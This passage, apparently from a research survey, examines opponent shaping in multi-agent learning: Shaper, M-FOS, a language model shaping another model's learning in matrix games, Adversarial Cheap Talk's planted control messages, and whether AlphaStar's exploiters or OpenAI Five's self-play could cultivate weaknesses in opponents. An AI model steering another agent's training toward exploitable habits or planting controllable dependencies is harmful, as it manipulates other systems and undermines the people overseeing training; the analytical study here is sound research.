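Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS into a method called Shaper. It uses one recurrent network, which plays the game directly. The network's internal memory carries over from episode to episode while the opponent learns, and resets only when a new opponent arrives. The series of episodes against one opponent is called a trial.

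They also used a stricter test than most, fixing the shaper's parameters after training and playing it against newly initialised learners. A shaper that had merely adapted to the quirks of one training partner would do badly. In matching pennies against 20 such learners, Shaper averaged 0.9 per round and their version of M-FOS averaged 0.8. A method called the Good Shepherd, which remembers only the previous round, averaged 0.0. An agent that cannot change its strategy during a trial can do no better than choose heads or tails with equal probability, because the opponent will learn to beat any other strategy.

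When Khan and colleagues wiped Shaper's memory between episodes, its average payoff in matching pennies fell from 0.5 to 0.0 with two-round episodes but stayed at 0.5 with 100-round episodes. A long episode gives the agent time to work out the opponent's current policy from scratch and exploit it before the opponent's next update. The agent can do this without having influenced the opponent's learning beforehand, so even a large payoff against a learner in a zero-sum game is weak evidence of cultivation.

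Another of their tests comes closer to detecting an investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, they let the opponent learn for two episodes and then froze it. Rewarding cooperation could no longer influence the opponent, so the best course was to defect against whatever policy remained. Shaper switched to defection and averaged −0.8. A version without memory across episodes did not adapt and averaged −1.25. If an agent cooperates only while its opponent can still learn, influence over that learning is a good explanation for the cooperation.

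A different problem arose in the Coin Game, where trained shapers had learned to move around the grid quickly and could take every coin before a beginner reached one. The beginner lost heavily and learned almost nothing. Anyone looking only at the scores could mistake this for a weakness the shaper had planted in the beginner. Khan and colleagues recommend first checking that a beginner can learn against an ordinary agent with the same amount of practice as the shaper.

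Shaper was also tested in a larger grid-world version of the matrix games. Agents with a limited view collect two kinds of token, then interact to settle a round, and the tokens they hold set the odds of each move. In the prisoner's dilemma version, Shaper changed what its opponent learned by limiting what it could experience. Shaper took most of the defection tokens early in the trial, so the opponent was left with cooperation tokens, earned some reward with them, and kept collecting them. The two agents scored 22.44 and 21.49 points per episode, far more than the 5.56 each that two naive learners scored.

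The zero-sum version gave a much weaker result. Shaper gained 0.14 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and M-FOS gained 0.11. Two naive learners trained together finished at −0.10 and 0.10, so some of Shaper's margin may come from chance or from a difference between the two roles. (These scores are per episode, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.9 per round in plain matching pennies.)

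Training these shapers also required an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly altered copies of an agent and scores each over a full trial. With ordinary reinforcement learning, M-FOS gained only 0.04 in the same game. Khan and colleagues conclude that only evolutionary training works over such long horizons. PBT uses a similar kind of selection.

### Language models as shapers

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026), Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested whether one language model could shape another. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each played by producing a single token, such as "H" or "T".

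In the ShapeLLM method, a trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The opponent updates its parameters after every episode, using only that episode's rewards. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, using its total reward over all five episodes. The shaper's prompt includes the previous round and a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred in the trial, while the opponent's prompt includes only the previous round.

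Segura and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 200 to 300 rounds of updates with five random seeds, then had each pair play 100 games. For comparison they trained pairs in which both players were naive learners, using ten seeds for chicken. The average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
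| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. The shaper therefore came close to the highest score the game allows, against an opponent that could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. In chicken, pairs of naive learners settled on one player swerving and the other going straight, and which player swerved varied between runs. The shaper got the better role, going straight, in every run.

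During training in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. Holding it steady looks like a sacrifice, because the shaper gives up a point each time it cooperates with a cooperator. This pattern developed across many trials, so it does not show the shaper giving up points early in a trial to gain more later in the same one.

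The matching pennies result is the most striking and needs the most care to interpret. The opponent lost about 99.5% of its rounds and did not learn to choose at random, which would have let it break even. With the standard settings, naive learners in this game had settled on fixed choices instead of mixing, so Segura and colleagues cut these learners' learning rate to a tenth of its value in the other games. The shaper's learning rate was more than twice the opponent's. A learner that has settled into a predictable pattern and rarely tries anything else gets little evidence that it should change, and slow updates make change even harder.

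The evaluation also paired each shaper with the opponent it had trained against, whereas Khan and colleagues tested theirs against new opponents. Segura and colleagues don't mention restarting the opponent between trials. Part of the shaper's advantage may therefore come from long adaptation to one particular partner. However, they also trained other shapers against opponents with different starting habits, and those shapers averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 in matching pennies.

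A control experiment tested whether the extra information alone explained the results by giving one naive learner the counts of past moves within each episode. Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies stayed at the level of two naive learners. In chicken, the better-informed player earned more than its opponent, but this reversed when the opponent had a different starting bias. The experiment rules out the counts within an episode as the cause, but the shaper had both a longer memory and a longer credit horizon, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

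ShapeLLM also worked in a cooperative setting, the stag hunt, where both players gain most by choosing the riskier option together. Pairs of naive learners usually settled on the safe option and averaged 1.30. With a shaper in the pair, both players averaged 3.96.

### Influence planted in training and used afterwards

In all of these experiments, the shaper benefits while the opponent is still learning or soon afterwards. An adversary could also influence training in a way that becomes useful only after training ends. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) tested this with an adversary that could only add messages to the victim's observations. The messages were irrelevant to the task, and the adversary had no access to the victim's parameters.

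The researchers trained the adversary over the course of the victim's learning, as in M-FOS. Depending on its goal, the adversary could stop the victim from learning the task or help it learn faster. With a further training scheme, it could also use the messages to control the victim's behaviour after training. The victim had come to depend on these messages, which a sensible learner would ignore.

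That comes close to a planted weakness, but it does not meet the third condition, because the adversary was not competing with the victim in a game and gave up nothing to gain its influence.

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* also proves that such an adversary has no influence over a tabular learner, which stores a separate entry for each situation. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so what it learns in one can change what it does in another. Experiments with very simple learners could therefore underestimate an adversary's influence over a large network.

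### What the successful experiments share

Every shaper that beat a learner by a wide margin had a credit horizon covering several of the opponent's updates. The horizon was 100 updates for M-FOS and five for ShapeLLM. LOLA accounted for only one update, which made it play heads and tails with nearly equal probability in matching pennies.

The shapers could also track what the opponent had learned. Shaper and ShapeLLM kept information from earlier episodes, and in the small games M-FOS received the opponent's parameters as input. Memory across episodes mattered most when single episodes were too short to reveal the opponent's policy.

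The learner was predictable as well. LOLA was given the learner's rule for updating. M-FOS and Shaper met a long series of beginners that all learned in the same way, so a plan that worked on one was likely to work on the next. ShapeLLM faced one opponent whose learning rule didn't change.

Finally, the opponent learned only from its games with the shaper, so no other agent could correct the habits the shaper encouraged or exploit them first. Large self-play systems often do not meet this condition because they give each learner many different opponents.

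The pairs of naive learners received credit one episode at a time, and in the prisoner's dilemma they ended in mutual defection whether they were small policies or language models. Neither side led the other into cooperation and then exploited that cooperation, so in these games shaping did not emerge from ordinary learning between two adapting agents.

How much carries over to larger games is uncertain. The small games show that a training procedure can find profitable ways to influence a learner without knowing its learning rule, but the search there takes little compute. In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 trials with 100 opponent updates each, or about 400,000 updates per batch. Repeating a StarCraft agent's training on that scale would be infeasible. An adversary in a large system would have to learn from far fewer attempts, against an opponent whose behavior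 takes much longer to develop.

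## AlphaStar: exploiters in a league of StarCraft agents

DeepMind's AlphaStar trained some of its agents solely to beat others, so it is a natural place to look for opponent cultivation in a large system. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

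Training began with networks that imitated human games, one for each race. Twelve agents started from these networks and trained in parallel by reinforcement learning for 44 days. Three main agents, one per race, were to become the finished players. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by all the players. All twelve saved frozen copies of themselves as they trained, and these copies, almost 900 by the end, formed the league.

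The agents differed in whom they played, when they saved a copy, and whether they then reset, which meant going back to the imitation network and losing everything learned since:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents (35% of games); all saved players (50%); saved main agents they can no longer beat, and saved main exploiters (15%) | Current main agents, or saved copies of them | All saved players |
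| Save a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset | Never | After every save | With 25% probability after each save |

Main exploiters practised against saved copies when they won less than 20% of their games, because an agent that nearly always loses learns little.

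At AlphaStar's processing speed of about 50,000 steps per second, 2 billion steps take roughly 11 hours. In *TStarBot-X*, a paper on a later StarCraft project at Tencent, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) estimated that AlphaStar's main exploiters reset about once a day and its league exploiters about every two days. AlphaStar made a decision every 0.37 seconds on average, so a main exploiter could play on the order of two million games between resets, far more than the 300 in the earlier example of a sacrifice that pays off.

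### Choosing opponents by how often they win

Vinyals and colleagues used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) to pick an agent's opponents from the league. PFSP favours opponents that the agent struggles against. If opponents were picked at random, the agent would spend most of its time beating old players. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, PFSP gives that opponent a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ and picks opponents in proportion to their weights. A larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents.

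The paper does not specify a value for p. Suppose p = 2 and an agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its PFSP games. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used a different rule, x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents. For the same three opponents, it gives shares of 18%, 50% and 32%.

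The effect is stronger in a large league. Suppose a main agent beats each of 499 saved players in 90% of games, then an exploiter saves a copy that beats the main agent in 80% of games. The main agent would play the new copy in one game in 500 under random selection, but in about one in nine under PFSP with p = 2.

This directs training at whatever habit the copy exploits, without anyone having to identify the habit. The main agent keeps losing to the exploit, so training changes the behaviour that makes the exploit work. As the main agent's results against the copy improve, the copy's weight falls and other opponents take its place. If the main agent later forgets how to beat the copy, the weight rises again.

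PFSP would treat a planted habit the same way as an accidental one, and would do nothing about either if no saved player exploited it. To preserve a weakness in a main agent, an adversary would therefore need every saved player to avoid exploiting it, including copies of the eight other exploiters, which were also searching for weaknesses.

### How an exploiter's play could reach its later opponents

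Each of the twelve agents had its own learner, which updated only that agent, using the games scheduled for it. When a main exploiter played a current main agent in one of the exploiter's scheduled games, only the exploiter learned from it. In the main agents' own scheduled games, opponents included saved copies of exploiters but no exploiters that were still learning, so an exploiter could influence a main agent only through those copies.

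For main exploiters, this rules out cultivation almost by construction. A main exploiter resets at the same moment it saves a copy of itself, so by the time a main agent trains against the copy, the exploiter has lost what it had learned about the main agent's weaknesses. Its successor might benefit from a bad habit that the copy caused in the main agent, but it starts from the imitation network and has to find the habit for itself. Between one reset and the next, nothing a main exploiter does can improve its own later results by changing a main agent. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is absent, which is a stronger finding than if training hid it.

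A league exploiter has more time to respond to changes in the main agents, because it keeps its parameters after three saves out of four. A main agent can change by training against the exploiter's saved copy. The main agent then saves a copy of its new version within about 11 hours, and the league exploiter can play against that copy. If league exploiters always ran to their time limit before saving, they lasted four saves on average, or nearly two days. Over the whole run, one or two would be expected to last more than a week.

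But under PFSP, an agent gains little influence by losing. With p = 2, a copy that beats a main agent in 80% of games gets 64 times the weight of one that wins 10%. A league exploiter that lost on purpose would therefore produce copies that the main agents rarely played.

The exploiter's best chance of cultivating the main agents would be to win with a weaker exploit than its best one. Suppose it can exploit one flaw for an 80% win rate and another for 65%. If it uses only the second flaw when it saves a copy, the main agents repair that flaw and may leave the first one open. The exploiter gives up 15 percentage points and can return to the better exploit later. This would meet all four conditions for cultivation, provided that no other exploiter found the first flaw in the meantime.

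Exploiters also influenced training in two less direct ways. Their saved copies served as opponents for the league exploiters, whose own copies then trained the main agents. Their results also affected when they saved and reset. A main exploiter could postpone its reset until the time limit by keeping its win rate just below 70%, but every deliberate loss would lower its reward.

Main agents are better placed to cultivate opponents than exploiters are. They never reset, and they play 35% of their games against current main agents. The Zerg agent therefore learns partly from the Terran agent's current play, and the Terran agent soon meets the changed Zerg agent. Only pairs of main agents keep learning from each other's current play without either agent losing what it has learned. Main exploiters also learn from the current main agents, but a main agent does not train on its results in those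 games, so it gets no reward for misleading an exploiter and no penalty for losing to one.

### What the reward paid for

AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting, so a move in the first minute could receive full credit for a win ten minutes later. Training also rewarded main agents for following strategies taken from human games and penalized agents for straying from the imitation network. None of these terms depended on later games, so the credit horizon was one game.

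The agents' memory was also limited to a single game. AlphaStar's network received everything observed since the start of the current game but, unlike Khan and colleagues' Shaper agent, nothing from earlier games. Any plan AlphaStar carried from one game to the next would have had to be in its parameters.

The league also lacked the copying step of population-based training (PBT), which had revealed hidden incentives in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. An agent that reset went back to the imitation network, however well other agents were doing. If an exploiter had happened to benefit from a habit cultivated in its opponents, no other agent would have copied its parameters.

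League exploiters and main agents may therefore have had an incentive to influence opponents, but the training procedure gave them no credit for acting on it. They could still have influenced opponents by accident or learned an aim that extended beyond the current game. Vinyals and colleagues report no cases of either and describe no tests for them.

In its announcement, DeepMind compared the exploiters to friends who help a player practise, and said they focus on "helping the main agent grow stronger by exposing its flaws". That was their purpose in the design, but a main exploiter's reward was a point for beating a main agent. It gained nothing when the main agent improved, and its later games became harder.

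The exploiters helped because of how the league used their wins. It saved copies of them, so the main agents could practice against each successful exploit, and PFSP ensured that they did so often. An exploiter revealed the flaws it found because it had to use them to win, not because it was trying to help the main agents.

### Measurements from the league

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution by training smaller leagues with and without them, using one map, only Protoss agents, and 10 billion steps. They measured the main agents' Elo rating and each league's relative population performance, which is the expected result when two leagues play their best mixtures of agents against each other. A high score means that a league can exploit others without being easy to exploit itself.

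| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters added as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the paper's rating formula, the 284-point difference between the first and last rows means the stronger main agents would win about 67% of games against the weaker ones. If the exploiters had mostly given main agents new weaknesses, one would expect adding them to make the main agents weaker. However, an average improvement doesn't rule out that the exploiters introduced a few weaknesses while helping to repair many others.

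Another set of experiments used only main agents and measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was 46% for pure self-play, 69% for choosing uniformly among past versions, 70% for PFSP alone, and 71% for an equal mixture of self-play and PFSP. The mixture also had the highest Elo rating, 1,540. Pure self-play still produced a strong agent, rated 1,519, while PFSP alone reached only 1,273 and uniform selection 1,143. Playing past versions thus protected agents against forgetting, which would otherwise have left weaknesses that an adversary could preserve without having to create them.

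In the full league, the main agents' ratings rose steadily while those of the main exploiters fell. The main agents also did better over time against opponents that Vinyals and colleagues had trained separately for 17 held-out strategies. They took both results as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. Han and colleagues similarly noted from the table of results between players that main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents late in training.

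The exploiters' ratings show no overall recovery. If cultivation had been widespread and successful, they should have recovered at some point, as earlier sacrifices led to wins. This is only moderate evidence against such cultivation, because the ratings count results against the entire league. An exploiter that beat the current main agents by using one specific weakness could still have a low rating. Averages over days of training could also hide a brief episode of sacrifice and later gain.

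The researchers also calculated the league's Nash equilibrium, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit, at successive points in training. Recent players had most of the weight. Player 40, for example, entered the mixture when it was saved on day 20, but five days later newer players dominated it and it had dropped out. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, old players would have regained weight. The analysis shows that new main agents generally replaced old ones, but it doesn't identify where any agent's remaining weaknesses came from.

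Cycles were common elsewhere in the league. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with win rates of at least 70% that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. Almost 900 players can form about 120 million trios, so roughly one trio in 40 was a cycle that included an exploiter. With so many cycles, an observer looking for bait in the records would find many sequences that resembled it, even if no exploiter had steered a main agent.

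The tests against humans provide little evidence about any of this. AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the public game server, which chose its opponents. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. They stopped one round of testing after 50 games because players had worked out that they were facing AlphaStar. Repeated play against a frozen agent would still have tested for exploitation rather than cultivation.

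### Why exploiters fell behind in later leagues

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reimplemented AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale and trained it for ten days. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all playing Protoss on a single map. The exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent.

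Huang and colleagues suggest that free exploration stopped working once the main agent was strong, because an exploiter starting from the imitation network had too many possible strategies to search. Their system, ROA-Star, therefore gave most exploiters a particular human strategy to pursue. When an exploiter reset, it had a 50% chance of starting from the imitation network with a strategy that the main agent carried out badly, and a 30% chance of starting from the latest main agent and refining a strategy that agent already won with often. In the remaining 20% of cases, it trained as in AlphaStar.

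After ten days, both main agents played against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star's agent won at least 44% of its games against every opponent, while the reimplemented AlphaStar's agent won only 1% against its hardest opponent. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star if that opponent came from ROA-Star's league, since AlphaStar's agent had never trained against it. Still, the result shows that a league can leave severe weaknesses in its main agent because its exploiters don't find them.

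The original AlphaStar had such a weakness too. Huang and colleagues found in the published replays of its games against humans that strong players had beaten it easily with a "cannon rush", an early attack in which a player builds defensive cannons close to the opponent's base. They also observed that AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it often failed to see an unusual attack coming. Forty-four days of training against exploiters had not removed the weakness, but the lack of scouting is a simpler explanation for this than cultivation, in which an exploiter would have preserved it.

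They tested a remedy by training agents to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and rewarding them for scouting that improved the prediction. After five days, the main agent's win rate against one strategy was 52% with this training and 22% without it. Against three other strategies, the training raised the win rate by between 6 and 10 percentage points. So at least some of the weaknesses that remained after training against exploiters came from not knowing what the opponent was doing.

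### Exploiters that inherit from earlier exploiters

Han and colleagues had a worse version of the same problem. AlphaStar's league produced game data about 73 times as fast as theirs, and their exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent after a reset. They addressed this by letting exploiters inherit parameters from earlier exploiters.

An "evolutionary exploiter" plays against the main agent for one learning period, saves a copy, and then continues from the saved evolutionary exploiter with the best win rate against the current main agent. This restores the selection step of PBT, which AlphaStar's league lacked. If playing against one exploiter's saved copy happens to leave the main agent with a habit that exploiters of the same line can use, those exploiters will have high win rates and the next exploiter will inherit from them. Selection could therefore reward a line of exploiters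 for its influence on the main agent.

Han and colleagues warn that evolutionary exploiters easily "over-exploit" the main agent. If learning periods are too short, the league fills with strong exploiters that use similar strategies, and the main agent's value (presumably its estimate of its chances of winning) changes sharply. The exploiters disrupted the main agent's learning by winning too much with one strategy, and nothing in the account suggests that they gave up wins to do it.

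The main 57-day experiment used a milder version, the "adaptive evolutionary exploiter". It inherits only from a saved exploiter that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. Only the newest member of each line is eligible, and the one closest to 50% takes priority. If none qualifies, the new exploiter starts again from an imitation network. This was meant to supply opponents slightly weaker than the main agent but still able to exploit it.

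This rule gives a small advantage to lines of exploiters that stay just below a 50% win rate. In an example that Han and colleagues work through, one saved exploiter is winning more than half its games when the next learning period begins, so the new exploiter can't inherit from it and starts afresh. One period later, the main agent has brought the saved exploiter's win rate down to 48%, and its line resumes. If it had won slightly less at first, its line would have continued without a break. The rule therefore selects for restraint, but cultivation also requires a later payoff. Within each period, the ordinary reward for winning discouraged restraint, and Han and colleagues report no exploiter that held back.

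The exploiters kept pace with the main agent throughout training. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against each of the 583 saved players except a few of the most recent exploiters. We would expect this pattern if exploiters find weaknesses and the main agent then repairs them. Cultivation followed by exploitation could also produce it, and nobody ran the comparisons on these leagues that would distinguish the two explanations.

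### Testing against opponents that no longer learn

Most tests of league-trained agents freeze the agent and let others look for its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues invited three leading professionals to play 20 games each against the finished ROA-Star agent. The professionals could watch replays and reconsider their strategies during breaks. ROA-Star did well at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It finished 12–8 against one and 10–10 against each of the other two. Since the agent was frozen, the professionals' improvement can only have come from learning to exploit it.

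In 2026, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* tested fighting-game agents with a program in place of human experts. It froze agents trained by several methods, then trained a new exploiter against each one with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. League training made agents more robust than some alternatives did, but exploiters still learned to beat the league-trained agents about 94% of the time. Human players also beat the tested agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then using well-timed low kicks.

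*Learning to Contest* (2026) studied six agents sharing a resource that one of them might try to take for itself. League training, in which agents faced a growing pool of learned exploiters, gave better protection than training against one fixed adversary. On an exploitability scale where 6 meant no protection, league-trained agents scored between 1.20 and 1.51. Agents trained against the fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24, depending on how much agents lost in a conflict. The fixed adversary always claimed the resource, so agents that trained against it did not learn when resistance was worthwhile.

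Even a frozen agent's behaviour can depend on earlier games if the agent remembers them. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker agent to take advantage of flawed opponents, using a league, a set of deliberately flawed players and frozen past versions of the agent. These past versions could remember previous hands. A player could, in principle, bluff for small stakes in early hands to mislead such an opponent, then profit in later ones, even though the opponent's parameters stayed fixed. AlphaStar's saved players had no memory of earlier games, so an exploiter could not have misled them in this way.

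## OpenAI Five: one network playing both sides of Dota 2

OpenAI's Dota 2 system was a single network trained against itself, with no separate exploiters. In most games the same parameters controlled both teams, so any weakness that one side induced in the other would also have been its own.

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps also march from each base along three paths, or lanes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019. A separate copy of the same 159-million-parameter network controlled each hero, acting about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. OpenAI limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and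 left some choices, such as which items to buy, to hand-written scripts.

The network trained with PPO for 180 days, spread over ten months. It played 80% of its games against its own latest parameters and 20% against saved past versions.

### How training picked past versions

OpenAI Five played past versions of itself to prevent what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. An agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can win with a narrow set of strategies, and it forgets how to play against other opponents. Dota 2 is vulnerable to this because it is non-transitive, according to Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021) in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*.

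Each saved version i had a quality score qᵢ, and training picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. A new version joined the pool every 10 iterations (320 gradient steps) with a score equal to the highest already there. If a saved version beat the current network, its score stayed the same. If it lost, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(N·pᵢ),

where N is the number of saved versions and η is 0.01.

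Suppose the pool holds three versions with scores of 0, −1 and −2. They are picked as opponents 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the current network beats the third version, that version's score falls by 0.01/(3 × 0.09), or about 0.037, to −2.037. A win against the first version would have lowered the first version's score by only 0.005.

A rarely chosen version loses more score per defeat, but it also plays fewer games, and the two effects cancel. If the current network beats version i with probability w, version i's score falls by an average of ηw/N for each game against the pool. Two versions that start with equal scores therefore drift apart only if one loses a larger share of its games. In a pool of three, after about 520 games, a version that loses 90% of its games becomes half as likely to be picked as one that loses 50%.

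In OpenAI Five, an old version's score never rose, so when the network forgot how to beat that version, it regained its share of games only as the other versions' scores fell. AlphaStar instead sampled opponents according to current win rates.

### Why a planted weakness earns nothing

Let J(θ, φ) be the average score of a network with parameters θ against one with parameters φ, counting both sides of the map equally. One team's gain is the other's loss, so J(θ, φ) = −J(φ, θ). When the same parameters play both sides, J(θ, θ) = −J(θ, θ), so J(θ, θ) is zero for every θ. A network playing itself therefore can't raise its average score through anything it does to its opponent, even over a long series.

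The network can still learn from them, because each update makes it better at beating the current copy as if that copy would stay the same. If the network has a bad habit that some counter beats in 65% of games, neither side gains an advantage from the habit until the network learns the counter. After that, both sides have the habit and the counter, so each wins half the time. A version without the habit would now win more often against the current copy, so training favours dropping it. In this kind of self-play, a weakness survives most easily when nobody exploits it, but a cultivator needs to exploit it.

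A network could behave differently on the two sides of the map, Radiant and Dire. For example, it might have the habit only as Dire and use the counter only as Radiant. Its average score would still be zero because it plays both sides, but training on its losses as Dire would tend to remove the habit. Berner and colleagues report that, before teams chose their heroes, the network estimated Radiant's chance of winning at 53% or 54%. Players also think Radiant has an edge, so the estimate gives no sign of a large weakness on one side.

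The cancellation also depends on how OpenAI defined the reward. Besides winning, the network earned points for gains such as gold, experience and damage to buildings. Two copies could both have collected some of these points by leaving each other alone. OpenAI (2018) subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's to stop the agents from finding situations that rewarded both sides. If a truce earned every hero 10 points, each would have zero after the subtraction.

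In OpenAI Five's training, a move could have received credit for its effect on the opponent's learning within the same game, which was impossible in AlphaStar's exploiter games. The machines running the games loaded new parameters about once a minute, and a 45-minute game took around 90 minutes to run, so the opponent changed dozens of times during the game. By the end of the project, the credit horizon was 14 minutes of game time, enough to cover more than 20 of these changes. But both sides loaded the same update. A half-minute segment of one game also made up no more than about one part in 2,000 of the data for a gradient step, so its influence would have been very hard to detect among the other causes of winning and losing.

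### Saved copies and their descendants

In the other 20% of games, the scores don't cancel, so the current network can raise its average score by exploiting a saved version. It cannot change how that version plays, because the saved version is frozen.

The common lineage still leaves one way to gain from cultivating weak opponents, because today's network is also a future opponent. If the network keeps a bad habit for a while and wins only 40% of its games against the existing pool, its average win rate falls from 50% to 48%, since those games are a fifth of the total. The copies it saves have the habit too. If its descendants later lose the habit and beat those copies 65% of the time, their average rises to as much as 53%. Over a long enough period, the line of networks wins more games than it would have without the habit, so the incentive is present in the sense that Krueger and colleagues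 use.

The training procedure gave this incentive little chance to take effect. Credit did not carry over from one game to the next, so training would have discouraged the early losses. The weak copies' quality scores also fell as descendants beat them, so training picked those copies less often. The descendants would also inherit the habit along with the parameters and would have to unlearn it before they could benefit.

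OpenAI Five had no population from which selection could copy a successful line. The engineers did select to a small extent, because they sometimes reversed a change to the game or the network when the agent's rating fell. That would have worked against a line that sacrificed results for later gain.

Changes to the network could weaken the saved versions in the opponent pool. OpenAI changed the network more than twenty times during training with a method it called surgery, which carries old parameters over to a new design. Every saved version had to go through surgery too. Berner and colleagues warn that if surgery failed to preserve a version's behaviour exactly, the frozen copy would play worse from then on.

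### The one-on-one bot and its bait

The closest thing to a lure in the project's history came from OpenAI's earlier bot, which played one-against-one Dota 2. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the days before the bot's matches at The International, the game's annual championship. On the Wednesday, the newest bot was losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. The team considered reverting to an older version, then noticed that the bot played extremely well after that wave. Its early losses were baiting other bots into attacking too aggressively. With more self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait. In the meantime, OpenAI used Monday's bot for the first wave.

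The bait was a real sacrifice, but the baiting side gained from its opponent's mistake within the same game, so ordinary reinforcement learning could reward the tactic. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that baiting made the other bots aggressive in the first place. The known effect of baiting on their learning was to remove that weakness. OpenAI describes the episode in only a few sentences and gives no measurements, so it is unknown how often the bait worked or for how long.

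Human players found other weaknesses. The professional Pajkatt beat Monday's bot by buying a magic wand early, drawing the bot into a fight and healing himself. OpenAI chose which sets of items the bots could use in training, and none included an early wand, so the bot could not learn to respond to one through self-play. OpenAI then added the item set to training.

At a public event, players then tried to beat the bot by any means in more than 1,000 games. OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three types:

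- Players repeatedly drew the bot's creeps into chasing them, until dozens were following them around the map and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items made a player faster than the bot at the start, which allowed an early kill.
- Very skilled players landed three to five damaging spells in quick succession and killed the bot before it grew stronger.

OpenAI compared fixing these exploits to fixing the wand problem, which suggests gaps in the bot's experience, an explanation that fits the item trick best. The rules allowed a copy of the bot to lead creeps around the map, so self-play could have reached that tactic but apparently did not. There is no sign that an earlier copy of the bot won games with any of the three methods, as we would expect if the weakness had been cultivated.

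Another episode points to experience missing from training. OpenAI describes a test player who kept beating the one-on-one bot until the team varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties more widely in training. He then started to lose, although the team had not removed or replaced any training opponents.

### Ratings and professional matches

The average score between identical copies is always zero, so it cannot show whether the network is improving. OpenAI instead rated OpenAI Five against 83 fixed reference agents, most of them earlier versions of it. On this scale, random play scored 0, a hand-written bot scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. A lead of 8.3 points meant winning about 80% of games. OpenAI calculated a new rating about every two hours from a batch of 750 games.

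If the network had been giving up winning chances to shape its future opponents, its rating should have fallen and later recovered, but a fall can have other causes. When Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, they found that the item Divine Rapier could set off a feedback loop that made the agent worse against reference opponents. With the item banned, the rating kept rising. They suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the network to estimate its prospects, because a dead hero drops it and anyone can pick it up. Both sides of a self-play game can therefore decline together without either steering the other into it.

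A rating on the curve could also rise because the network had learned to exploit habits peculiar to its ancestors, since most reference agents came from the same line of networks. Matches against people provided an independent check. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won three games and lost five against a team of commentators, the professional team Team Secret, and two teams at The International. From October 2018 to April 2019, it won all 12 listed games against four professional teams, ending with two against OG.

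OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the first to what OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes as strategic pushes by the human players, and the second after back-and-forth team fights. The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* observed that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up. OpenAI traced part of this aggressive style to an earlier rule that gave every hero its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. The couriers kept bringing healing supplies, so heroes could attack without going home. OpenAI had switched to one vulnerable courier per team only six days before, though it did not blame the switch for the losses. The environment thus produced a habit that might otherwise be attributed to the influence of opponents.

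OG also planned to separate the bots, according to The Register (2019), but still lost the first game to the finished system despite leading slightly in kills after 18 minutes.

### How the public beat OpenAI Five

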